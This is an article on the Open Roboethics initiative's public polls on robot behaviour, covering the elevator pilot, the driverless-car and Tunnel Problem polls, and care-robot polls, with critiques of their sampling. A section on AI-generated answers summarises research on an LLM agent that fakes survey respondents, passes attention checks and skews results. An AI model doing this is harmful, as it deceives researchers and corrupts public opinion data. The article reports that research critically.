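# The Open Roboethics initiative and its use of public polls in robot ethics

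## What the Open Roboethics initiative was and how its method was meant to work

The Open Roboethics initiative (ORi) began in 2012 as a think tank at the University of British Columbia in Vancouver. Its members treated how robots should behave as a question for the public. Between 2012 and 2016, they ran online polls about robots at home, driverless cars and autonomous weapons, and published the answers for people who design or regulate robots. The organisation still exists as the Open Roboethics Institute, but polling is no longer its main work.

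Roboethics is the study of ethical, legal and social questions about robots, including how a robot should behave. The word came into use around a symposium in 2004. Veruggio and Operto (2006) defined it in *Roboethics* as "the ethics inspiring the design, development and employment of Intelligent Machines", which places responsibility with the people who build and use the machines. Some debates in the field are speculative, such as whether robots should have rights. The Open Roboethics initiative (ORi) worked on everyday questions that engineers have to decide, such as what a delivery robot does when someone is in its way.

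AJung Moon, then a graduate student in mechanical engineering, started the group. The Open Roboethics Institute's *About Us* names Moon as the founder (Moon's own 2014 biography says "co-founder") and thanks five founding members and advisors: Gianmarco Veruggio and Fiorella Operto, who had written that definition, the engineers Elizabeth Croft and Machiel Van der Loos, and Jason Millar, who works on the ethics of automation. Volunteers did much of the work on the polls. ORi's partner, Robohub, a robotics news and commentary website, published the polls and the results. Robohub's *Open Roboethics Initiative* page describes an international, interdisciplinary group that gathers feedback from stakeholders to inform decisions about design and policy. A stakeholder here is anyone who makes, regulates, uses or is affected by a robot.

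ORi became a non-profit corporation in 2017, with Moon, Millar and Shalaleh Rismani as directors, and moved into research and consulting on the ethics of AI and robotics projects. The consulting led to a method for drawing up an ethics strategy, which ORi released free in 2019 as the Foresight into AI Ethics toolkit. ORi still did some survey work, and has worked with the Korea Transport Institute since 2017 on public views of self-driving cars. It also ran roboethics competitions in 2021 and 2022 and, from 2021, set up learning hubs (reading and discussion groups for undergraduates) at three Canadian universities. A new team of directors took over in 2022, and Moon became an advisor. In 2024 and 2025 ORi held roundtables on robots and workers at the Canadian Robotics Council's symposium. At the later one, the Canadian Robotics Council's *From Dialogue to Design* (2025), participants worked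 on adapting the toolkit to robots in the workplace. In *How Canada Should Navigate the Tension Between Jobs and AI-Driven Automation*, Rismani, Moon and colleagues (2026) turned the discussions into a brief for the federal government's consultation on AI. They proposed "automation stewards", workers trained to guide the introduction of robots from the earliest stages. ORi also contributed to the People's Consultation on AI, a rival consultation organised by critics of the government's thirty-day one. The Open Roboethics Institute's *Community Roundtable*, in Montreal on 25 February 2026, was an open evening at which people could develop submissions together. According to Future of Good's *People's Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026), the organisers sent 65 submissions to the prime minister and two other ministers on 30 March. In the covering letter, which Marita (2026)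 forwarded to fellow participants, Cynthia Khoo of the research centre Citizen Lab linked to ORi's roundtable as one of the community meetings behind the submissions, but did not say which submission, if any, came out of it.

### From a question to a design or a rule

Moon, Ergun Calisgan, Operto, Veruggio and Van der Loos presented the plan, which predates the polls, on 22 April 2012 at We Robot, a conference on robots and the law in Miami. The programme lists the talk as work in progress, under the title *Open Roboethics: Establishing an Online Community for Accelerated Policy and Design Change*. "Open" meant what it means in "open-source software". Solomonoff (2014), in *Cognition as a Service*, an opinion piece by an open-source advocate, compared the idea to Wikipedia and Linux. In this account, policymakers, engineers and users would share opinions and working technical implementations,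 which would speed up the discussion.

The method had four steps. ORi would pose a concrete case, and stakeholders would answer it, ideally with their reasons. ORi would then publish the answers, and designers and lawmakers would use them. Each step rests on a different kind of assumption.

Concrete cases are attractive because people can answer them without holding any theory of ethics. Moon's standard example is a robot with an urgent package that finds somebody already waiting for the elevator. But a case helps a designer only if it resembles situations that real robots will meet and includes the details that matter. ORi's own members often chose those details. According to a post on Robohub, for example, the question of whether a care robot's owner should influence its decisions came from a discussion at one of their meetings. The wording also matters, since people may answer differently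 when a question supplies a different context (a framing effect).

Collecting answers assumes that respondents can speak for the people the robot will affect. ORi usually used reader polls, which were short online questionnaires open to anyone who visited the page. Its samples were therefore self-selected, meaning that respondents chose to take part rather than being drawn at random from a population. In a representative sample, a researcher chooses or weights the respondents so that their answers can stand for a defined population. Visitors to a robotics website may well see robots differently from everybody else.

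A random sample of the public would not have settled the matter either, because there is no agreement on who counts as a stakeholder. Such a sample would contain hardly any roboticists or regulators and few wheelchair users, and the idea of a stakeholder doesn't determine how much weight a wheelchair user's answer should get relative to a manufacturer's on a question about wheelchairs. ORi still faced this problem more than a decade later, when Rismani and colleagues reported that firms bringing in robots often struggle to decide who should represent the workers.

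The request for reasons came from an earlier project. Before ORi existed, Moon had worked with Peter Danielson and Van der Loos on an online survey of nine questions about contentious uses of robots, some of them military. Participants answered each question yes, no or neutral and had to attach a reason. They could write their own or vote for one that an earlier participant had left. More than 250 experts and laypeople took part.

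Voting keeps the number of distinct reasons small enough for someone to read them all, and it shows how many people support each reason as well as each answer. This helps a designer more than the answers alone would. If the most popular reason for rejecting a care robot is that it acts without asking, for example, the designer knows what to work on. Respondents to that survey did consider a robot's autonomy when judging whether it was appropriate, and the technology's efficiency did not by itself determine how much autonomy they would accept. However, later participants see what earlier ones wrote, so their answers are not independent, and a well-phrased early reason has an advantage.

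Publishing the results could only work if the right people read them. Robohub was a sensible choice for reaching roboticists, but a less obvious one for reaching legislators. The more of a site's readers build robots, the better the results reach builders, but the less the poll respondents resemble the wider public whose views the builders were supposed to learn.

The last step depends most on people outside ORi. A designer needs a decision that is still open, a way to turn a percentage into a specification, and a reason to defer to strangers. Rismani and colleagues report that participants from industry, unions and universities at the 2024 and 2025 roundtables agreed that automation projects go badly when organisations do not properly engage the people whose jobs will change. Most organisations have no formal process for doing so, and workers' views arrive too late to influence the main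 design choices. Those findings concern employees already inside the firm, whereas people answering an online poll with no link to any particular product are further from the design decisions.

### The elevator pilot

ORi once carried out every step from question to working robot. Moon gives the fullest account in Robohub's *What should a robot do?* (2014). It concerns the elevator case, in which a robot with mail to deliver needs an elevator, a person is there too, and the two cannot ride together.

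The team varied three things. The person was empty-handed, carrying heavy items, or in a wheelchair. The person was either waiting for the elevator or already inside it. The mail was either urgent or not. Three conditions, two positions and two levels of urgency make twelve scenarios. In each of them the robot had four possible behaviours:

- It could yield, with the words "Go ahead. I will ride the next one."
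- It could do nothing and stay standing by the elevator.
- It could refuse to yield, announce that it had urgent mail, ask the person to get out, and take the elevator.
- It could open a dialogue, telling the person that its errand was urgent and asking whether they were in a hurry.

Eight people ranked the four behaviours by appropriateness for each of the twelve scenarios in an online survey. The team used the rankings to calculate the most and least appropriate behaviour in each scenario.

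The team then trained a machine learning algorithm by trial and error. For each scenario, the algorithm tried a behaviour and received a reward, which was largest when the behaviour was the respondents' favourite and most negative when it was the one they liked least. Training continued until the algorithm consistently picked the favourite. The team then put the result on a PR2, a research robot made by Willow Garage, and programmed the robot to detect which of the twelve scenarios was closest to its situation and act accordingly.

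Moon had expected the person's circumstances to matter. The article points out that someone in a wheelchair, already on the elevator and unable to take the stairs, may not feel obliged to get out for another person, let alone for a robot. Yet the respondents' first and last choices turned on urgency alone:

| Robot's task | Most appropriate | Least appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent mail | Open a dialogue | Do nothing |
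| Non-urgent mail | Yield | Refuse to yield |

When the mail was urgent, respondents ranked standing there in silence below ordering the person out of the elevator, even when that person used a wheelchair. This may be because a robot that blocks the doorway without explanation is unsettling and also delivers its mail late, but the survey didn't record reasons for the rankings, so nobody can check.

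The small sample and the wording of the options are both reasons for caution about the pattern. Eight people, or two from each group if evenly split, cannot represent the industry, government, users and academia that ORi wanted to involve. With so few respondents, a majority of five to three becomes a tie if one person changes their mind, and a real effect of the wheelchair could easily go undetected. In two of the four behaviours, the robot tells the person that its errand is urgent. If respondents saw the same wording in the non-urgent scenarios, the robot was lying in both of those behaviours. The only honest options left were to yield or to stand still, so yielding would win for reasons that have little to do with how people think the elevator should be shared.

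Did the learning step add anything that a table with twelve rows would not? As far as the robot's decisions go, it seems not. Write $s$ for a scenario, $a$ for a behaviour and $R(s,a)$ for the reward. The algorithm's task was to find, for every scenario, the behaviour with the highest reward:

$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a R(s,a)$$

But the team had already calculated the respondents' favourite and built $R$ so that this maximum matched it. The algorithm therefore recovered by trial and error what the team could have entered directly. Two rows would have been enough, one to open a dialogue if the mail is urgent and one to yield otherwise.

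Trial and error is useful when nobody can specify the best action beforehand, for example because an action's consequences only appear several moves later. If there were too many scenarios to ask people about, a robot would instead need to generalise from the few they had ranked to the rest. Ten features with three values each, for instance, make 59,049 scenarios. The pilot could not test this kind of learning because respondents had covered all twelve scenarios on its list. The PR2 generalised only when it matched a real corridor to the closest of the twelve, and Moon describes that matching as something the team programmed.

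The pilot showed that questionnaire results can be used to program a robot's behavior. The Open Roboethics Institute's *If a robot can’t share the elevator, should it yield?* presents the pilot as an example of ORi's whole concept and tells readers that their input "directly affects how a robot behaves". That was true of the survey behind the PR2 because the people who wrote the questions also programmed the robot. The pilot therefore left out the step that depends most on other people, in which an outside designer comes across the results, believes them and finds a use for them.

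The team presented the robot at the We Robot conference at Stanford in 2013, and an eight-author account of the work appeared as a chapter in the essay collection *Robot Law* in 2016.

### Whether a preference can show what is right

Even a perfect sample, with thousands of properly weighted respondents who all understood the question, would show only that most people prefer a behaviour. It would not follow that the behaviour is right. Majorities have approved of treating minorities badly, and the wheelchair user in the elevator case belongs to a minority. The poll gave a benign result because the respondents had benign preferences. If six of the eight had wanted the robot to order the wheelchair user out, the reward scheme would have trained it to do so, and no step in the procedure would have flagged a problem.

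How much this weakens ORi's case depends on what it was claiming, and its claims varied. The title of the 2013 conference paper refers to "socially acceptable robot behaviours". A survey is good evidence for that, since acceptability is largely a matter of what people accept. The subtitle of Moon's article promises robots that "know right from wrong", a much more ambitious goal that no ranking can achieve by itself.

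Moon's article argues that what a robot should do, like what a human should do, depends on the situation and on whom you ask, since people's values rest on different cultural, religious and other beliefs. People with different values still get along every day as neighbours and colleagues, within shared frameworks that keep them from crossing each other's boundaries. A robot therefore needs to fit into such a framework, and a designer can find out what that framework is by asking people.

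There is good evidence that views differ. Nomura, in *General Republics’ Opinions on Robot Ethics*, put open-ended questions to 100 people in each of four countries. People in Japan tended to take the ethical issues of robotics more seriously than people in the United States, Germany and France did, while Germans tended not to connect robotics with ethics. But this is a weak reply to the objection, because disagreement about a question does not show that every answer to it is equally good. The variation is also a problem for the method. If the answer depends on whom you ask, a poll gives the answer of whoever happened to reply, and a robot that follows it will impose that group's norms on other people when it is used elsewhere.

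The other part of the answer, the respondents' liking for dialogue, is more promising. Moon took this as a sign that robots' ability to communicate and negotiate with people until both sides agree on an outcome may matter more than principles that fix a robot's decisions in advance. Moon was already building a robot along these lines, which makes short, jerky, hesitant movements when it and a person reach for the same object, much as a person would. In *Beyond Moral Dilemmas*, Arnold and Scheutz similarly treat working out what a robot should do as "an ongoing, adaptive project" rather than a technical puzzle.

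If the robot negotiates, it takes the elevator because the person standing there agreed to wait, and the consent of the person affected is a better justification than a vote among eight strangers. Negotiation also makes the poll less important. The designer only needs it to learn that people would like to be asked, and the robot finds out the rest on the spot.

A preference for dialogue does not answer the moral questions about fairness. A robot that asks "are you in a hurry?" still needs a rule for what to do when the answer is yes, and the pilot's four behaviours did not include one. Someone has to decide how insistent the robot may be, and how it should treat people who cannot hear it or who feel unable to refuse a machine that belongs to their employer.

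Collecting reasons would have helped here, because anyone can examine a reason on its merits, however many people voted for it. For example, "she cannot take the stairs" is a good argument for yielding even if only one respondent in eight thought of it. The earlier survey by Moon, Danielson and Van der Loos had collected such reasons, but the elevator pilot collected only rankings. ORi's one complete run therefore used the half of its method most open to the objection.

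Negotiation also takes time, which is plentiful in an elevator lobby but not in Millar's Tunnel Problem, where a driverless car has no time before it must kill either a child in the road or its own passenger.

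## Reader polls on driverless cars

ORi and Robohub ran ten reader polls on driverless cars in 2014, the fourth of which was about the Tunnel Problem. The series began on 29 April with Robohub's *Reader poll* (2014), which asked readers to help shape the future of the technology, and a new poll followed roughly every two weeks until September. Each had a few multiple-choice questions, sometimes with space for readers to explain their answers. Most questions were about ordinary matters of design and law. In Robohub's *How do you want to interface with your autonomous car?* (2014), for instance, 77% of respondents wanted the car to alert them by voice or sound, and 73% wanted to give it instructions on a touch screen.

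In the first poll, which drew 114 responses, 66% of respondents said they would pay more than $3,000 extra for a fully autonomous car, and only 5% said they would never buy one. In Robohub's *What do people think about autonomous cars?* (2014), ORi contrasted these results with a 2010 Accenture study, in which 51% of people would not have felt comfortable using such a car. ORi suggested that attitudes might have changed in four years, or that the poll had attracted people from the technology industry, since most of Robohub's readers worked in technology or were enthusiasts.

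### The Tunnel Problem poll

Jason Millar set out the dilemma in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014). You are riding in a driverless car on a single-lane mountain road, approaching a narrow tunnel. A child tries to run across the road, trips and blocks the entrance. The car can go straight and kill the child, or swerve into the wall and kill you.

Millar was mainly interested in who should decide what the car does, and argued by analogy with medicine. Doctors do not decide for a patient whether to have chemotherapy or be resuscitated, because these are deeply personal moral questions and imposing an answer would be paternalistic. For the person in the car, the tunnel case is also an end-of-life decision, so a designer who settles it in advance for every customer is paternalistic. Millar accepted that asking drivers about every possible crash would make the cars impossible to build, but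 held that, as in medicine, only sufficiently serious decisions would need consent.

ORi asked readers both questions in the poll and gave the main results in Robohub's *If death by autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?* (2014). Of the 113 respondents who gave their sex, 93 were men and 20 were women. Sixty-four percent said the car should go straight and kill the child, while 36% said it should swerve. ORi had expected most people to struggle with the question, but 48% called it easy, 28% moderately difficult and 24% difficult. When asked who should determine the car's response, 44% chose the passenger, 33% lawmakers, and 12% manufacturers or designers.

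A week later, in Robohub's *My (autonomous) car, my safety* (2014), ORi sorted the written reasons into categories. Among people who would go straight, 32% blamed the child for being somewhere unsafe, and 20% said a car should always put its passengers first. "I bought the car. It should protect me," one wrote. Another 13% said they wanted to live, and 13% argued that fewer people would buy cars that might sacrifice them, so society would lose the safety benefits. Smaller groups thought an adult's life was worth more economically (5%) or worried that swerving could cause a worse accident (2%).

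Among respondents who wanted the car to swerve, 36% gave altruistic reasons, such as always choosing a child's life over their own. Others said that the child had more years to live (14%), that a human driver would swerve (14%), that they did not want the guilt (11%), or that passengers accept a risk when they get into the car (11%). The remaining 14% gave no reason for swerving but said that the car should be able to slow down in time.

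Respondents gave less varied reasons for their choice of who should decide. Of the reasons for choosing the passenger, 55% appealed to people's freedom to make life-and-death decisions for themselves. Those who chose lawmakers cited impartiality (30%), democratic legitimacy (27%) and the need for one set of rules for all cars (27%). Most of the reasons for choosing manufacturers were about their expertise.

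ORi inferred that there are limits to what designers and manufacturers should decide for users, and that driverless cars need much more discussion among stakeholders than other consumer technologies. The 12% for manufacturers and designers fits that conclusion. However, Millar's essay linked to the poll in the middle of an argument that designers should not decide, so some respondents had probably just read the case for one of the answers. Millar also helped analyse the results. Even a fair vote would not settle who has the moral authority to decide.

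### What 113 volunteers can show

If ORi had drawn its 113 respondents at random from a population, the usual 95% margin of error on the main result would be

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.64\times 0.36}{113}}\approx 0.09$$

or about nine points either side of 64%. But this formula covers only the luck of the draw, and these respondents had selected themselves. The resulting error could be much larger than nine points, and nothing in the data reveals its size or direction.

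Only 20 of the 113 respondents were women, which could have affected the result. About 72 respondents wanted the car to go straight, but ORi did not publish the split by sex. If all 20 women were among the 72, giving men and women equal weight would raise the figure from 64% to 78%. If none of them were, it would fall to 39%. Neither extreme is likely, but the published numbers are not enough to determine which side would have a majority in a balanced sample. Reweighting by sex would also not correct for the respondents being readers of a robotics site, who may not be typical of men and women in general.

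The results for smaller groups support even weaker conclusions. Two percent of the people who would go straight is one person, or two at most. About 14 people wanted manufacturers or designers to decide. The percentages ORi gave for their reasons (63% for expertise, 13% for never trusting lawmakers) are consistent with eight written answers, five giving the first reason and one giving the second. ORi also reported that nobody aged 45 or over wanted lawmakers to decide, but it didn't report how many respondents were that old. Given 33% support overall, chance would produce this result about one time in seven if there were five such respondents, and about once in 400 times if there were fifteen.

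More answers would have helped with the small groups but not with self-selection. The Moral Machine, a later online game built on similar dilemmas, attracted about 2.3 million volunteers, according to Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*. For a sample that large, the formula above would give a margin of error of less than a tenth of a percentage point, but it still would not apply because the participants selected themselves.

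A self-selected sample can still show that some people hold a view and what reasons they give for it. That is nearly enough to support ORi's more modest conclusion, that there is no consensus on what the car should do. About 40 people disagreed with the majority, and they were about as likely as the majority to find the question easy.

### A choice between two certain deaths

Millar designed the Tunnel Problem so that somebody was sure to die, but some respondents did not accept this. About five said the car should slow down in time, and their answers still counted as votes for swerving. Some of the altruists said they would take their chances in the crash, even though swerving meant certain death in the scenario. The 36% therefore overstates how many respondents were willing to die for the child.

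A month later ORi ran a poll in which braking was one of the options. It used two cases from an article in *WIRED* by Patrick Lin, who writes on the ethics of robots. In one, the car must hit either a motorcyclist with a helmet or one without, and in the other, either an SUV or a compact car. Robohub's *Autonomous car poll* (2014) has the results:

| What the car should do | Two motorcyclists | SUV or compact car |
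|---|---|---|
| Brake and do nothing else | 45% | 37% |
| Lack the ability to tell them apart | 30% | 25% |
| Hit the better protected (helmet, SUV) | 2% | 20% |
| Hit the less protected (no helmet, compact) | 10% | 3% |

Another 3% wanted the car to choose between the motorcyclists with a random number generator. ORi added them to the 45% who chose braking and concluded that almost half of its respondents preferred random chance to an informed decision. That is a generous reading, because only the 3% explicitly chose a random outcome. The others may have chosen braking in a straight line because many people would expect a careful driver to do that.

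The low support for hitting the rider with the helmet is easier to interpret. This option probably does the least physical harm, but it punishes someone for taking a precaution, and Lin had warned that it might discourage riders from wearing helmets. The choice between an SUV and a compact car involves no such unfairness, and 20% of respondents chose the least harmful option there. Respondents did not favour punishing bad behaviour either, as 70% rejected a rule that the car should always hit whoever is breaking traffic laws.

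ORi also asked readers what general rule driverless cars should follow. Just over half (52%) wanted to minimise overall harm by spreading it between pedestrians and passengers, 20% would put pedestrians ahead of passengers, and 13% would do the reverse. Among those who favoured one group, about two in five chose passengers, compared with 64% in the tunnel poll. ORi found the contrast surprising. It did not report how many people answered this poll, and they may not have been the same people who answered the tunnel poll. The questions also differed, as the tunnel question had no middle option and asked respondents to imagine themselves as the passenger.

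### Are such dilemmas worth asking about?

Bryant Walker Smith, a specialist in the law of automated driving, thought such dilemmas were getting too much attention. In *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley*, published on Robohub in January 2015, Smith complained that the question journalists, regulators and academics now asked most often was whom a car should kill. Such cases should be very rare once the technology works, because a car that drives carefully and brakes quickly will avoid most of them. In the remaining cases, the car will be unable to determine how many people are in the next vehicle or exactly what a collision would do to them, so a rule about whom to spare may be impossible to apply. Smith proposed giving weights to general rules, such as slowing down, avoiding humans and staying in the lane. Smith thought the important question was how safe the cars must be before they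 go on sale, given that human drivers kill tens of thousands of people a year in the United States alone.

The robocar commentator Brad Templeton makes a similar case in *Enough with the Trolley problem, already*, and cites a Robohub survey as evidence that people are deeply divided even when they have time to think. The post dates from 2013, so Templeton must have added the sentence about the survey later. Templeton expects companies to program cars to obey the rules on right of way, which usually means staying in the lane, and says that people who dislike the outcome should change the law.

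This criticism of the tunnel scenario seems right, since an engineer learns little about braking software from a case in which braking is impossible. The best reply is that the poll's second question, about who should decide, still matters. Smith's rules conflict in the tunnel, where the car cannot both stay in its lane and avoid the child, so someone has to decide how much weight each rule gets. Someone also has to decide how safe is safe enough, which Templeton calls one of the rare questions that policymakers should answer instead of vendors. Robohub's readers had a lot in common, yet no option for who should decide won a majority among them. The readers were answering about a single dilemma, though, and a person who wants to choose between their own life and a child's may be happy to leave the rest of the car's settings to someone else.

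### Who may ride alone

Other polls in the series covered everyday situations. In May, ORi asked whether people without a licence should be allowed to ride alone in a driverless car. According to Robohub's *Kids with wheels* (2014), 52% said no for children under the driving age, 38% said yes, and 10% said yes with conditions such as training. Respondents were more willing to allow seniors who had lost their licence (67% yes, 26% no) and legally blind people (58% yes, 37% no).

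The May question did not specify whether the car might need a human to take over. ORi guessed that respondents were worried about emergencies, and in August it asked about this directly, using the example of a passenger under the influence of drugs or alcohol. In Robohub's *If drinking and driving, ride the car that doesn’t need your input* (2014), 94% of respondents would allow the ride if the car never required human input, while 77% opposed it if the car sometimes did. So the May figures probably combine answers from people imagining two kinds of car.

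This comparison is among the more informative results of the series. The same readers answered both versions, so their enthusiasm for technology cannot by itself explain the very large difference in their answers. A regulator still couldn't use the 94% to estimate public support, but could reasonably conclude that anyone asking about "driverless cars" needs to specify which kind.

Participation seems to have fallen by the last poll, which was about jobs. ORi reported in Robohub's *Impact of robocars perceived as net positive even if jobs are displaced* (2014) that 90% expected driverless cars to have a positive effect on society overall and "only one participant (2%)" expected a negative one. One person rounds to 2% only if there were between 41 and 66 respondents.

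### Open polls and AI-generated answers

Anyone repeating these polls today would also have to check whether the respondents were human. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood 2025, *PNAS*) describes an AI agent built to fill in questionnaires. It ran on OpenAI's o4-mini with a prompt of about 500 words. For each survey, the program gave the agent invented personal details, such as age, education and income, and a memory of its earlier answers to keep them consistent. It also simulated mouse movements and typed with plausible mistakes. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, and Westwood found that a user could instruct it to push a poll's result in a chosen direction. Westwood urges researchers to reconsider their reliance on surveys that are easy to enter and do not use random samples.

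There is less evidence that this is happening on a large scale. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from twelve survey companies as probably non-human, with the exception of Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, where it flagged around 16% of 400 responses. Prolific, which sells access to survey participants, funded the study and made the detection tool. Westwood objected that outsiders could not check the tool. The study's lead author, Andrew Gordon of Prolific, thinks poor-quality human answers are the bigger problem. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes one source of such answers, a global trade in which people share tips on getting into paid surveys and sell each other worker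 accounts.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that it is much easier for an AI to complete a survey from a link than to stay in a managed panel, where the company tracks each participant's devices and behaviour over time. (*PNAS* rejected the reply, and Gordon is one of its authors.) This defence does not apply to a reader poll, which is just a link on a public page. In the Tunnel Problem poll, 32 fake answers would have been enough to turn the majority for going straight into a majority for swerving. AI-generated answers are no reason to doubt ORi's 2014 results, which predate these tools and came from unpaid respondents, but they are a reason not to revive the format.

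### The surveys with the Korea Transport Institute

ORi's later car surveys were much better. Its partner, the South Korean government's transport research agency, funded them from a four-year government grant. Open Roboethics Institute's *Changing Roles and Responsibilities* (2020) reports on the first, a 2017 survey of 1,252 people in the United States and 500 in South Korea about cars that drive themselves but need a human ready to take over. When a car brakes to avoid a collision, 49% of the Americans and 36% of the Koreans thought the driver should be able to override it, even at a higher risk of crashing. Almost 40% of the Koreans were unsure, so the lower figure does not mean that most of them were against it.

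The 2018 survey on sensors that monitor the driver had 1,374 American participants. ORi balanced the sample by age and sex and randomised the order of paired questions. In Open Roboethics Institute's *Internal Sensors* (2018), 64% supported making these sensors mandatory in semi-autonomous cars, and 49% in manually driven ones. Both questions opened with a story about a texting driver who hits a pedestrian, which may have raised support. Most participants (72%) also said that buyers should be able to refuse to share the sensor data with the manufacturer, even for improving safety.

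The sampling had improved, since the participants were no longer readers of a robotics site and there were enough of them to compare age groups. But the report's claimed 3% margin of error rests on the assumption of random selection, as does the nine-point margin for the Tunnel Problem. Balancing a sample by age and sex does not correct for other differences between people who take online surveys and people who don't.

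ORi also interviewed 23 Canadian drivers in 2018 to help shape the polls of the next two years. It recruited them mainly through social media and word of mouth, and 14 were 35 or younger. ORi wrote in *Public Perception and Ethics of Implementing Cars with Automated Features* (2018) that it was surprised that many did not want to take control back from an automated feature as long as it was safe. They were also unsure how a car and driver could hand over control safely, which the multiple-choice surveys had not asked about. The partners had completed three surveys and the interviews when ORi wrote its overview of the collaboration. ORi later posted data from a 2020 poll.

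### Who used the results

The polls reached many people. Gizmodo covered the one on unlicensed passengers, and Robohub's editor, Hallie Siegel, shared the same results in *Kids With Wheels* on Slashdot, a discussion site for technology readers, where they drew 437 comments. Siegel's role at Robohub meant this was partly promotion. According to Queen's University's *The ethics of driverless cars*, the Tunnel Problem attracted hundreds of thousands of readers and commenters online, so its poll recorded the views of a tiny fraction of them.

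Researchers also made some use of the answers. Millar, who had helped to write the poll, cited both sets of Tunnel Problem results in a 2016 paper proposing a tool for evaluating the ethics of decisions that designers build into robots and self-driving cars. Templeton's use of the poll was more independent, but it drew only on the fact that people disagree.

No carmaker or regulator is documented as having used the 2014 polls. The Korean surveys came closest, since a government agency had asked for them. Open Roboethics Institute's *Public Opinion Surveys on Self-Driving Cars* states that they "will support policy development" in South Korea, but names no rule or guideline that drew on them.

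## Polls and competitions on care and home robots

ORi and Robohub also ran reader polls about care robots, which look after people at home. Unlike a self-driving car about to crash, these robots usually have time to negotiate with people.

In one poll, readers chose the tasks they would be comfortable giving to a robot caring for an older relative. According to Robohub's *Readers optimistic about role of robots as care assistants for seniors* (2014), most accepted a robot that reminded the person to take medicine (94%), raised the alarm after a fall (91%) or cleaned the house (84%). Fewer accepted a robot that helped with using the toilet (56%), dressing (50%) or bathing (47%). ORi noted that the popular tasks generally involved no physical contact. Physical contact can't fully explain the results, though, because cooking doesn't involve it and got 59%, the same as feeding.

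Only 6% of respondents expected a robot to keep a senior company but increase their isolation, a risk some roboethicists had warned about. Most (53%) thought it would be good company and also help the person socialise with others, for example by video call, while 28% expected it to help only with socialising. Among respondents with a background in robotics or a related field, 60% expected both benefits, compared with 44% of the rest. ORi warned that few people had taken part, so this gap may be due to chance. If the gap is real, polls of robotics enthusiasts overstate how welcome care robots are.

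The next poll asked how much contact between a senior and a robot caregiver is acceptable. In Robohub's *Robot caregivers* (2015), 48% said it should depend only on the senior's preference, and 34% said any amount was acceptable, most of them on condition that the senior also had regular human contact. Another 10% wanted as little contact with robots as possible, and 2% wanted a regulator to decide. ORi took this to mean that its respondents, most of whom worked in or near robotics, trusted seniors to choose for themselves. But the question did not mention dementia, as ORi acknowledged, and it gave respondents no other reason to override a senior's preference, which made it easy to defer to the senior.

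### Emma, Jack and the owner of the robot

In February 2015, ORi asked about two cases in which a patient's wishes conflict with their health. Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic, is too frail to cook or fetch things, so she has a care robot at home. Her doctor has advised her to stop drinking, but she orders the robot to bring her a drink. Jack is 42 and severely obese, and can no longer move his right side after a stroke. His doctor has advised a healthy diet to lower the risk of another stroke, but he orders his robot to bring him junk food. Both patients depend on the robot, so if it refuses, they lose a choice that other adults with the same habits still have.

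Respondents said whether the robot should never, sometimes, often or always obey if the patient owned it, and again if someone else did. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports the results from 325 responses. In both cases, more than three quarters said the robot should obey at least sometimes if the patient owned it, but fewer than half said so if someone else did. Almost half of those who chose "always" when the patient owned the robot switched to "never" when someone else owned it. Those who chose "never" when the patient owned it kept that answer.

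ORi then asked directly whether the robot's decision to obey should depend on who owns it. Respondents split evenly.

These results may be consistent, even though they look contradictory. Support for obeying at least sometimes fell by more than 25 percentage points and nobody moved the other way, so more than a quarter of respondents must have switched to "never". Others may have made smaller changes, such as from "always" to "sometimes". If everyone who changed their answers was in the half who thought ownership should matter, none of them contradicted themselves. But many people may have changed their answers and then denied that ownership should matter. ORi did not publish how each person's answers to the cases compared with their answer to the direct question, so nobody can tell which happened.

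The totals don't show that respondents shared a principle. When ORi asked them whether the answer depends on who owns the robot, as the article's headline says, half rejected the idea. A minority can shift the totals a long way by changing their answers according to ownership, even if everyone else ignores it.

Ownership may not have been the real reason for those who did change their answers. Some may have thought that people can do as they like with their own property, others that a hospital's robot is there to carry out the treatment, or that the hospital would be liable if Emma got worse. All of these views lead to the same answers in ORi's two cases, but they would lead to different answers elsewhere. If Emma had bought the robot herself and asked her doctor to set it up to keep her from drinking, a rule based on property would have the robot bring the drink, while a rule based on the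 robot's purpose would have it refuse. ORi would have needed cases like this to find out which rule its respondents were using. "Someone else" could also mean a daughter, a hospital or an insurance company, and people may not trust all three equally.

The wording also drew attention to ownership. Emma's case ended by asking what the robot should do if she owned it. The invitation to the poll, Robohub's *Should ownership influence the decision-making of a care robot?* (2015), quoted the respondent to the Tunnel Problem poll who expected protection from a car they had bought. Changing one detail and asking again suggests to people that the detail ought to matter. ORi could have checked for this effect by showing half the respondents only the version in which Emma owned the robot and the other half only the version in which she didn't.

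A designer could still learn from the poll that some patients will expect a robot they have bought to obey them, and that patients should know whose instructions a robot will follow before it arrives. But the results do not justify programming a robot to side with its owner, and they are not a reliable measure of how many patients would accept such a rule. Designers also could not program the middle answers as they stand, because "sometimes" does not specify when the robot should obey.

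### What the comments added

Respondents also left hundreds of comments, in which ORi found three main attitudes. People who put personal autonomy first thought the robot should follow the patient's command, often because "people should be able to do whatever they want with their property". A second group put what ORi called societal benefits first, although the comments ORi quoted were mostly about the patient's own health. The rest looked for a compromise. Robohub reports that the robot designers in ORi found many of these comments especially enlightening.

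Two of the compromises were concrete designs. One respondent proposed a mode in which the robot would refuse once or twice, perhaps with "caring rhetoric", and then obey. Another wanted the patient and the doctor to go through the robot's programming together.

For a designer, these two suggestions are more useful than the vote shares. The poll offered neither as an option, and both make the answer "sometimes" more specific. A robot that refuses twice and then obeys gives Emma time to reconsider but leaves her the final say. Programming the robot together would let her agree to limits in advance, regardless of who paid for the robot.

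These suggestions are not finished designs. Emma might learn to ask three times in a row, and if she and her doctor cannot agree on the settings, someone still has to decide. Some comments were useless as specifications. One respondent wanted care robots to "be wrong once in a while", as human nurses are. ORi's members wrote that this put them "right back to square one", but nobody should build a robot that makes mistakes on purpose when it hands out medicine.

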